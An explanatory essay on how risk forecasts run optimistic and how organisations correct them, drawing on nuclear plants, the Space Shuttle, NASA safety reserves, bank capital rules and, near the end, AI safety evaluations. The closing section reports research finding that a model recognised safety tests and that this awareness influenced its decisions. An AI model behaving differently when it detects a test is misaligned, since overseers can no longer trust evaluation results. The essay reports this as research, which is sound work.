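
Engineers list the ways an accident could happen, multiply the failure probabilities along each path, and add the results. Suppose an accident requires both a pump and its backup to fail, and each fails in 1% of emergencies. If the failures are independent, this path has a probability of 0.01%. If the only other path the engineers can think of has a probability of 0.02%, the total is 0.03%.

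A path that nobody thinks of adds to the actual risk but not to this total, so omissions always make the estimate too low. Wrongly assuming that failures are independent usually makes it too low as well. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

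Other errors can make the estimate too high. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) note that experts in early reactor studies overestimated how often the events that start accidents would occur, but that the failure rates assumed for components generally agreed with operating experience. The bigger problem is probably the accident paths that the analysis misses. For example, analysts had paid little attention to reactors at low power or shut down before a French study showed that, under some conditions, such a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power.

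New systems also have faults that their designers haven't found yet. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and early flights have removed many of these faults. In a sample of launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches.

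### The Space Shuttle

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on a given flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

The managers' figure was hard to reconcile with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, so even at that rate they would cause a failure in about 1 flight in 50. NASA officials replied that the record came from uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability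 was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The shuttles flew 135 times, and two were lost with their crews, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, and 39% if it had been 1 in 100.

NASA later used lessons from 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. According to a press report posted on collectSPACE, a spaceflight website, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. At those rates, the first 25 flights would have had 2.6 losses on average, but there was one. The chance of one loss or none would have been about 25%, so the record is compatible with the estimates but doesn't confirm them.

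In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used the same model to estimate the risk a detailed assessment could have found at the time. To approximate an assessment made without knowledge of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, they replaced the probabilities of the kinds of failure that destroyed the two shuttles with the much lower values from recent assessments. Just before the Challenger accident, the actual risk was about five times the resulting estimate. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, even a careful assessment would have put it at about 1 in 50.

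Engineers already knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints could fail in the cold and that foam from the external fuel tank could damage the shuttle. They had underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks underappreciated rather than unknown.

### Reserving part of the allowed risk

NASA's *System Safety Handbook* introduced a way to allow for unknown and underappreciated failures. NASA first sets a safety threshold, the highest total risk it will tolerate when a system begins operating. It then reserves part of that risk for these failures, and the risk engineers calculate must fit within the rest. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) sets out the method.

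Benjamin and colleagues suggest sizing the reserve as a multiple of the known risk. If T is the safety threshold and r is the multiple,

highest allowed known risk = T/(1 + r)

They base r on the technology and on how the organisation is run.

| Type of system | Multiple r | Share of the threshold left for known risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0 | 100% |
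| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | about 1 | 50% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety still comes first | about 2 | 33% |
| New technology and significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 20% |
| New technology and extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | up to 9 | 10% |

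For example, suppose the threshold is a 1% chance of losing the crew and r is 4. The calculated risk may be at most 0.2%, and the other 0.8% is the reserve. A spacecraft with a calculated risk of 0.3% fails, because its estimated total risk is 1.5%. Its developer could improve the design until the calculated risk is 0.2%. Or it could relax the schedule and put safety first, which might justify lowering r to 2. The limit would then be 0.33%, and the spacecraft would pass.

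The reserve has the same effect as a correction factor of 1 + r, in this case 5. It largely overlaps with an allowance for the chance that the safety argument is unsound, so applying both in full would correct twice for much of the same risk. Combining the reserve with pessimistic assumptions in the risk assessment creates the same problem. Siu and colleagues recommend making the assessment as realistic as possible and leaving any extra caution to the decision-maker.

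Benjamin and colleagues use a multiple because fixing a known problem often prevents unknown ones too. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam, which also helped it find damage from micrometeoroids. But some fixes prevent only the known problem. Suppose a spacecraft has a known risk of 0.4% and an unknown risk of 1.6%, and its developer removes a failure path that contributes 0.2%. The known risk falls to 0.2% and the spacecraft meets the threshold, although its total risk is still 1.8%.

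The multiples are rough. The value of 4 comes largely from the Shuttle and the value of 9 from early Soviet rockets built in a hurry. Most of the older rockets had no risk assessment, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risks from the rockets' failure records. They offer the values as guidelines and recommend using better data where available.

Dezfuli and colleagues assign the job of justifying the reserve to the level of NASA above the organisation that must meet the limit. That organisation only has to show that its calculated risk is low enough. This is a useful safeguard because a team seeking approval has an interest in keeping the reserve small.

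### How the reserve shrinks

The reserve should shrink as engineers find hidden problems through flights and fix them. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of the rockets they studied halved after about 40 flights. If the spacecraft in the example followed this pattern and its known risk stayed at 0.2%, its total risk would fall from 1% to 0.5%, and the reserve could fall from 0.8% to 0.3%. NASA also expects the tolerable risk to fall over time, towards a stricter long-term goal, so a smaller reserve doesn't necessarily leave room for more known risk.

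This rate of improvement may not apply to safer systems. The American Atlas rocket had its first ten failures within 19 flights, so its engineers had many failures to learn from. A spacecraft with a 1% risk of loss per flight would average only 0.4 losses in 40 flights. Near-accidents can also reveal problems, but they lead to improvements only if the organisation acts on them.

The Shuttle's risk didn't fall smoothly either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) shows that it barely fell during the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the accidents. It also rose at times. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it increased by about 80% when NASA changed how it applied the tank's foam to comply with a rule against using Freon. It therefore seems safer to reduce the reserve when engineers have found and fixed specific problems than after a fixed number of flights.

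### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first full risk assessment of commercial nuclear reactors, predicted one core melt in every 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The observed rate is higher by every published count, but the counts vary widely.

Benjamin and colleagues include only the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju adds three less severe accidents in France and East Germany in which fuel melted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a reactor core. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on accident risk, gives the highest rate.

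| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

The observed rate is therefore between 4 and 15 times the 1975 prediction. The strength of the evidence also depends on which accidents are counted. If the prediction were right, the chance of at least three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be about 4%, and the chance of at least six in Raju's slightly longer period would be about 1 in 7,000.

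Fukushima can reasonably count as one accident or three. Raju prefers three, because three reactors melted down and the total of reactor-years includes all of them. That is the right count for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But one is the better count for testing the prediction, because three meltdowns caused by the same tsunami are not independent evidence against it.

A worldwide count also combines very different reactors. The 1975 prediction was for American plants, and only one of the three major accidents, Three Mile Island, was at an American plant. Siu and colleagues wrote their report partly because George Apostolakis, then a commissioner at the regulator, thought such comparisons oversimplified the problem. Visualizing Energy also considers the actual risk of core damage significantly lower than its simple average.

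However, the causes of the accidents suggest that the 1975 study missed some risks. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators made errors that were beyond the scope of risk analysis at the time. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction, so the study may have been roughly right about the risks it covered.

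It is unclear how much safer reactors have become. Two of the three major accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years. This suggests improvement, but even if the risk had been constant, there would have been a 17% chance of at least two accidents that early. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign of learning from past accidents.

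Predicted frequencies are much lower for newer designs. Westinghouse, an American manufacturer, predicts core damage in its AP1000 reactor about once in 2 million reactor-years. Raju calculates that frequencies this low are practically incompatible with the accident record, even if safety has improved greatly. The accidents all happened in older reactors, so they are stronger evidence against the prediction method than against any particular new design.

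### What trials without a failure can show

Engineers can also test a system many times and see whether it fails. If the chance of failure is 1% per trial, the chance of no failures in 299 independent trials is

0.99²⁹⁹ = 5%

About 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the risk of failure is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a system with a risk of 1% or more would pass them all at most 5% of the time. The probability that the risk is below 1% also depends on what was known beforehand, so it may not be 95%. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the risk, so "below 0.1%" needs about 3,000. If one trial fails, "below 1%" needs 473 trials instead of about 300.

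By this standard, the 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident supported only the claim that the risk was below 12%. They were compatible with NASA's later estimate of 1 in 10.

The trials also have to resemble actual use, which is particularly difficult to achieve when testing AI systems. Suppose a rocket never fails in warm weather but fails in 20% of cold-weather launches. If one launch in ten is in cold weather, the overall risk is 2%, but 300 warm-weather trials would show no failures. The trials must be independent too. If engineers run 30 different tests ten times each, and repeating a test always gives the same result, they have only 30 independent trials. If all succeed, those trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

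Engineers can learn more from the trials if they have other evidence about the system, such as an analysis of its design. Suppose this evidence makes them 90% confident that the chance of failure on each use is at most 0.1%, but they don't know how high it could be if they're wrong. Before any trials, they can't rule out a 10% chance that the system always fails, so the chance of failure on the next use could be just over 10%.

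After 300 trials without a failure, the system is very unlikely to be that bad. The worst remaining case is that the system, if it isn't as good as the engineers believe, fails about 0.4% of the time, which is often enough to matter but rarely enough to pass the trials. On that assumption, the chance of failure on the next use is about 0.11%. This approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the worst about whatever the evidence leaves open. Here the result doesn't depend very strongly on the engineers' initial confidence. If they had been only 50% confident, it would be 0.19%.

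### Physical safety factors

A physical safety factor is the load a structure can bear divided by the load it is expected to carry. Suppose a bridge beam is expected to carry 10 tonnes, and engineers test sample beams and find that they break at about 30 tonnes. The safety factor is about 3.

This margin is better founded than NASA's reserve because engineers can measure a beam's strength directly, by breaking as many samples as they need, whereas they can't directly observe a 0.2% chance of losing a crew. The extra strength also protects against overloads nobody foresaw, since the beam would hold 20 tonnes whatever the cause. A reserve of allowed risk requires only a lower calculated risk, which a developer can achieve with a better design or with more favourable assumptions, so it may not make anything stronger.

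Physical safety factors don't cover every kind of failure. A strong beam doesn't help if a flood washes away the bridge's foundations. People can also misuse the term. On shuttle flights before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded some O-rings to a depth of one-third of their radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He wrote that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

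Pressure to keep flying can also erode a genuine safety factor. NASA originally certified a shuttle engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. It later applied the rule to individual parts, including the turbine blades in a fuel pump. After inspectors found cracked blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit. Later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds.

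## How forecasters react to a known correction

Corrections based on past forecasts rely on forecasters continuing to make the same errors. A forecaster who wants approval and knows the correction may offset it by making her forecasts even more optimistic.

Suppose a safety team wants its systems released and has been stating risks at a third of their true size. For a system with a true risk of 1.5%, it states 0.5%. The developer notices the pattern and announces that it will multiply the team's figures by 3. The team then states 0.17%, and the developer corrects this to 0.5% and releases the system as before. The developer will eventually see from the record that harm is nine times as frequent as stated. If it raises the factor to 9, the team can lower its stated risk to 0.06%.

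The correction penalises honest teams. If a team honestly states a true risk of 0.5%, the developer corrects it to 1.5%, holds the system back and forgoes an average gain of 0.5 units. If the developer multiplied stated risks by 9 instead of 3, it would hold back even a system with a true risk of 0.2%. Honest teams can then get their safe systems released only by understating their risks too, so the correction encourages the understatement it was meant to offset.

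A team whose optimism is an honest mistake won't want to undo the correction, but it may start correcting its own forecasts, which the developer will then correct again. Either way, a correction factor is reliable only if it is based on forecasts by people who already knew about the correction. The original uplifts in public planning were not based on such forecasts.

In their textbook *Principles of Corporate Finance*, Richard Brealey and Stewart Myers state as a law that the share of proposals that clear a company's hurdle rate does not depend on the rate. Their evidence is one oil company, where about 85% of proposals cleared the hurdle both before and after top management raised it by several percentage points.

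This is weak evidence that managers inflated their forecasts. The share would also have stayed the same if they had stopped proposing projects that earned too little, and in that case the higher hurdle would have worked. The projects' later returns would show which explanation is right. Gormsen and Huber found that companies with higher hurdles reported higher realised returns, which gives some reason to think that managers do not offset the whole increase by inflating their forecasts.

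### Why a known bias loses information

If every team understated risks by the same known factor, the understatement would be harmless because readers could correct for it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why forecasts do not become consistent in this way when a forecaster can state any figure without penalty and nobody can check it. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

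In the release example, the developer wants to release systems with a risk below 1%. Suppose the team suffers less from an incident and wants to release every system below 3%. The team will then say whatever leads to a release about all of those systems. The developer can learn whether a risk is above or below 3%, but can't tell 0.5% from 2%, because the team describes both in the same way. A stricter threshold doesn't help, since the team will state a lower figure. The developer can only release everything the team recommends or nothing. If the recommended systems have an average risk of 0.8%, releasing them all is better than releasing none, but the developer loses 1 unit on average on each system with a 2% risk.

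A decision with more than two options allows more detailed messages. Suppose a board decides how many weeks of extra testing a system gets, and the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. The team knows the right number but would like the testing to be 2 weeks shorter. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the length chosen and the length it prefers. If the board added 2 weeks to every request, the team would respond by asking for 2 weeks less.

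The team then has only two credible messages. If it reports that the system needs less than 10 weeks, the board orders 5, the middle of that range. If it reports more than 10, the board orders 11. When the right number is exactly 10, the team would like 8, which is equally far from 5 and 11, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers the first message when the right number is below 10 and the second when it is above 10.

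The table shows the most informative reports possible for different sizes of bias. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| How much shorter the team wants the testing | Ranges it can credibly report (weeks) | Weeks the board orders | Board's typical error (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | The exact number | The exact number | 0 |
| 0.5 weeks | 0–6, 6–10, 10–12 | 3, 8 or 11 | 1.4 |
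| 2 weeks | 0–10, 10–12 | 5 or 11 | 2.6 |
| 3 weeks or more | None | 6 | 3.5 |

With a bias of 2 weeks, the board's typical error is 2.6 weeks, even though it knows the exact size of the bias. The board would do better to let the team choose, because the error would then always be 2 weeks. Favourable reports are also the least precise, since "less than 10 weeks" covers most systems, while "more than 10" is fairly specific.

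Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof but confirmed the theorem. The theorem's assumptions are a bigger limitation, because real forecasters usually have to support their figures and may be penalized for lying. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies senders who face a penalty for some false reports. As that penalty becomes small, his model approaches Crawford and Sobel's. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another standard approach, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A board can then assume the worst about any test result the team leaves out, which gives the team a reason to report it.

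### Fixed limits on spending

A company can also respond to biased forecasts by deciding in advance how much to spend. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* (Antle and Eppen, 1985) explains why this can be worthwhile even though the company will turn down some profitable projects.

Suppose a project is worth £110m. Its manager knows whether it needs £60m, £80m or £100m, but head office knows only that the three are equally likely. If head office pays whatever the manager claims to need, he will always ask for £100m and spend any surplus, which economists call slack, on his own comfort. Head office then gains £10m. If it sets a limit of £80m, it loses the project when the true cost is £100m but gains £30m in the other two cases, an average of £20m. A limit of £60m would bring an average of £16.7m, so £80m is the best of the three.

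The company now demands £1.375 for each pound it invests, although anything above £1 would be profitable. This requirement does not correct a forecast, and the manager can't undo it by changing his figures. The company loses the project if it costs £100m and funds £20m of slack if it costs £60m. Antle and Eppen's best policy balances these two kinds of waste.

Head office has to keep to the limit. If a manager proves that his project needs £100m, paying would still bring a gain of £10m. But if managers expect head office to give way, they will all ask for £100m. *Moral Hazard in Corporate Investment* points out that a fixed budget differs from a high hurdle because a company with a fixed budget must bear the expense of raising more capital before it can give way.

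Later models qualify the case for rationing. *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* (Paik and Sen, 1995) shows that rationing need not be the only rational policy when a project also depends on the manager's effort. *Capital Budgeting, the Hold-up Problem, and Information System Design* (Arya, Fellingham and colleagues, 2000) shows that the prospect of slack can motivate a manager to search harder for a good project. A budget also limits only total spending, so the most inflated proposals can still win if a company divides the money by comparing forecasts.

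### How supervisors test banks' forecasts

Banks make many forecasts and soon learn the outcomes, so they provide better evidence than most industries about how forecasters react to a known correction. Supervisors require each bank to have a minimum amount of capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses), and more if its assets are riskier. Large banks may use their own models to measure that risk. According to *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a bank that understates its risk needs less capital now but may face a penalty later.

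The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international banking standards, which countries put into their own rules. Each day, a bank estimates a trading loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days it loses more, called breaches, over 250 trading days, or about a year. An accurate model averages 2.5 breaches. The bank's required capital is roughly its own risk measure times a multiplier that rises with the number of breaches.

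The first multipliers come from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the current ones from its *Internal models approach*, and the probabilities from its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in the 1996 standard | Multiplier in the standard as of 2026 | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
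|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 100% |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The current multipliers are lower partly because they apply to a different measure of risk, the average loss in the worst cases. The proportional penalties have hardly changed, and ten breaches still raise the requirement by a third. Countries adopt Basel standards at different times, so some banks may still face the older figures.

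A bank with an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of a penalty in any one year, and a 68% chance of at least one in ten years. The test also misses many bad models. A bank that has breaches on 2% of days, twice as many as it should, escapes a penalty 44% of the time. At 3% of days, it escapes 13% of the time. If penalties started at seven breaches, an accurate bank would face one only 1.4% of the time, but the bank with breaches on 3% of days would escape 37.5% of the time. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, which is why the Committee chose graded zones.

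In 1996 the Basel Committee wrote that it had no interest in punishing banks solely for bad luck. But it said that supervisors should generally raise the multiplier for a bank in the amber zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound.

The probabilities in the table assume that breaches on different days are independent, but turbulent markets can cause several in a row at many banks. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the bank's multiplier rose after too many breaches, and that bankers blamed the breaches on market swings over tariffs.

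### Does the multiplier deter understatement?

The Committee chose the steps mainly to correct understated losses. A bank with five breaches in 250 days appears to be stating a loss that it exceeds on 2% of days. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss it exceeds on 1% of days is about 14% larger. The multiplier for five breaches is 13% higher than in the green zone. The Committee also allowed for the chance that extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve.

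A penalty that only restores the correct requirement does little to discourage understatement. Suppose a bank states losses that are 19% too low. If its results follow a bell curve, it will have breaches on 3% of days, and its current multiplier will average about 1.82, compared with about 1.53 for an accurate bank. It will still need about 4% less capital than the accurate bank. The penalties also come later than the savings.

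Larger understatements save a bank more capital, because the multiplier stops rising at 2. A bank that reports half its true risk will almost certainly end up in the red zone, but it needs only 2.00 × 0.5 = 1.00 units of capital per unit of true risk, compared with 1.50 for an honest bank in the green zone.

The main deterrent is therefore that a bank can lose permission to use its model. Supervisors can forbid its use, and a trading desk with more than 12 breaches in a year has to switch to the standardised approach, a set of Basel Committee formulas that leaves much less to the bank's judgment.

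### How banks have reported their risks

For loans, the main forecast is the chance that a borrower will default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 German banks that began using their own models to set capital requirements after 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for some years the stated risk of only some of a bank's loans affected its capital requirement.

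Some firms had loans from different banks, one where the bank's stated risk of default set its capital requirement and one where it did not. For the same firm in the same year, the stated risk was 22 to 29% lower on the loans where it set the requirement. At the median stated risk, this would reduce the required capital by roughly an eighth or more. Yet actual losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they stated.

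Before approving a model, supervisors required a bank to have used it internally for at least three years. That record did not predict how the model would perform once capital requirements depended on it. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the 12 months before the reform with loans made in the 12 months after. By 2010, banks were understating the default rate of the later loans by about 1 percentage point more than that of the earlier ones. The added understatement arose with new loans, perhaps because loan officers left out unfavourable information that was hard to verify. Banks did not lower their forecasts for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system.

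The understatement varied with the stated risk, so a single correction factor would not have fixed the forecasts. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups.

| Stated chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the stated one | Capital needed per 100 of unsecured loan, on stated risk | Capital needed, on actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
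| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Required capital rises fastest with stated risk for the safest loans, so a bank gains most by understating small risks, and banks understated these the most. Using actual default rates instead of stated risks would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Selection probably explains part of this pattern, because the loans with the lowest stated risks would include many whose risk the bank had honestly underestimated. The factor of almost 10 therefore overstates how much banks deliberately understated risk. Comparing forecasts for the same firm avoids this problem. Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less capital stated lower risks for the same firm, which honest error would not easily explain.

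American evidence points the same way. In *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, Plosser and Santos studied syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risks for the same loan, especially if it was large, risky or hard to assess. In an earlier version of the paper, Plosser and Santos found differences of up to 1 percentage point in the average chance of default across a portfolio.

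The risk estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in loan prices. These estimates were both too low and less informative, broadly as one would expect from Crawford and Sobel's model.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested the daily trading forecasts and found that banks with less equity (shareholders' money) had more breaches in the following quarter. The first draft, from 2014, reported three times as many breaches when equity was one standard deviation lower. Banks understated their risk most often when the whole financial system was under strain, so the forecasts were least informative when supervisors most needed them. The Basel multiplier was already in force, so it evidently did not remove the incentive to understate risk.

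A bank can understate its risk without falsifying anything. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that the stated risk depends on choices such as the simulation method and the length of the historical data, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. Stricter rules for one kind of risk can also lead banks to understate another. According to *A Comprehensive View on Risk Reporting*, banks whose trading is riskier report lower risks for their loans, particularly when they are short of capital.

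### The output floor

The latest Basel rules, known as Basel III, limit how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the output floor is fully phased in, the total risk figure used to set that requirement must be at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give.

The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk, but a bank above the floor still has an incentive to do so. Suppose the standardised approach gives a requirement of £100m, which puts the floor at £72.5m. A bank whose models give £50m needs £72.5m, so it gains nothing by understating its risk further, even if supervisors wouldn't detect it. A bank whose models give £90m still saves £10m if it can bring the figure down to £80m.

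The floor also affects banks whose assets are safe. If £50m is accurate, the bank must hold £22.5m more than its risk justifies. It could replace some safe loans with riskier, more profitable ones without increasing its requirement. The first Basel rules, from 1988, had a similar fault. They put loans into a few broad groups with fixed requirements, and critics said this encouraged banks to choose the riskiest loans in each group. Behn and colleagues still support limits on model-based reductions, because simpler rules leave banks less to exploit.

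### What each remedy needs

An organisation can score forecasts once it knows the outcomes. For example, it could charge a forecaster a fixed stake times (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if an incident happens and 0 if not. She expects to pay least when she states the probability she believes.

For rare harms, however, this incentive is very weak. If the true risk is 1.5% and the forecaster states 1% to get a system approved, her average charge rises by only 0.000025 of the stake, or (0.015 − 0.01)². The stake would have to exceed £400m for that rise to outweigh a £10,000 bonus for a release. Scoring works better when the event is frequent and when the forecaster has little to gain from the decision. It also requires an observed outcome, which a system never produces if the developer holds it back.

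Penalising the incident can be much cheaper than penalising the error in the forecast. If the forecaster keeps her £10,000 bonus but pays £1m whenever an incident follows, she gains from a release only when the risk is below 1%. Her interests then match the developer's, so she has no reason to mislead it. This works only if she can pay £1m and people can trace the incident to the release. Taking back only the bonus is not enough, because she would still have nothing to lose by recommending a dangerous system.

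Penalties tied to a forecaster's record, like the Basel multiplier, need many forecasts. A bank makes 250 forecasts a year, each with a 1% chance of a breach. A safety team that assesses ten releases a year would need 25 years to make that many. The penalties also have to keep rising with the size of the understatement of risk, or forecasters will benefit from large understatements.

Independent forecasters don't need a long record, but they need access to the same information as the people they check and must have no stake in approval. The stake matters a lot, since the same German banks did not have the same downward bias when their forecasts had no effect on their capital. A second forecast can also discourage understatement by making it easier to spot. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, although only 0.1% of the firms in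 their sample had one. A second forecast helps less if the second forecaster shares the bias, as outside evaluators of AI systems may if they depend on the developer for access.

A limit that ignores the forecast can work without honest forecasters or a record of outcomes, but it requires a measure that the forecaster can't easily influence, and it gives up some useful information. It can still leave room for the forecaster's judgment. In the testing example, the board could let the team choose any period of at least 2 weeks. The typical error would be about 1.8 weeks, compared with 2 if the team chose freely and 2.6 if the board relied on the team's reports. To set the minimum, the board needs only a rough idea of how much testing the systems need and how much less the team would like.

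## How accurate AI safety forecasts have been

To correct AI safety forecasts, a developer needs to know how optimistic they have been, and that depends on what it is forecasting. Before a release, it typically relies on four forecasts:

- the system lacks a dangerous capability;
- it will behave in use as it did in tests;
- its safeguards will stop people from misusing it;
- the environments used to test it will contain it.

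The evidence is best for behaviour, because OpenAI has published numerical forecasts and compared them with what happened. For the other three, most of the evidence is indirect.

### Whether a dangerous capability is absent

A developer tests for a dangerous capability by giving the system tasks that require it. If the system succeeds, it has the capability, but it may fail only because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or bad instructions. Researchers call this under-elicitation, and it always makes a system look less capable than it is.

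The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, knowingly accepts that some of its tests do not show everything a model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the longest cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. To keep results comparable, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. It allows up to 100 million in its larger simulated attacks, and thinks that recent models would improve further with more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the 2.5 million limit, and the sixth every time without it. AISI warns that results under this limit understate what models can do, so a developer should not use them to rule out a capability.

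Test results also go out of date. AISI received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview after testing an earlier one. The newer version became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one that no model had solved before.

AISI has revised its estimate of the trend in the same direction. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models substantially exceeded both trends. Anyone who planned with the first estimate would have expected task length to grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the second implies 5.9-fold growth.

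AISI says its fitted trend is not a prediction, so these revisions are not strictly failed forecasts. AISI also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was underestimating progress. However, those experts were forecasting the whole field rather than assessing one system before release.

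In biology, AISI reports that models far surpass PhD-level experts on written questions, but adds that knowledge alone is not enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. In a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, published in 2026, access to AI did not significantly improve results on the main measure. A forecast of practical danger based only on written answers would have been too pessimistic about these novices.

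The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. It could also have missed a real effect. If half the novices had access to AI, and AI doubled their chance of success from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 40% of the time.

Developers have also treated models as dangerous without having shown that they were. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them. If such a model turns out to be harmless, the developer has not made a false forecast, since it never claimed that the model was dangerous. But it has in effect already tightened its threshold, so adding a correction factor could correct for the same optimism twice.

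Estimates of AI cyber capability have tended to be too low, but the record is not enough to say by how much. For biology, the evidence is too mixed to tell whether estimates have been too low or too high.

### Whether behaviour in use matches behaviour in tests

Many safety tests consist of invented situations or unusually difficult requests, which a model can often recognise as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this at OpenAI by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or ordinary use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of records from ordinary conversations.

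Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use when the model can recognise the test. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of cases in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but automated monitors judged that this awareness influenced GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated conversations.

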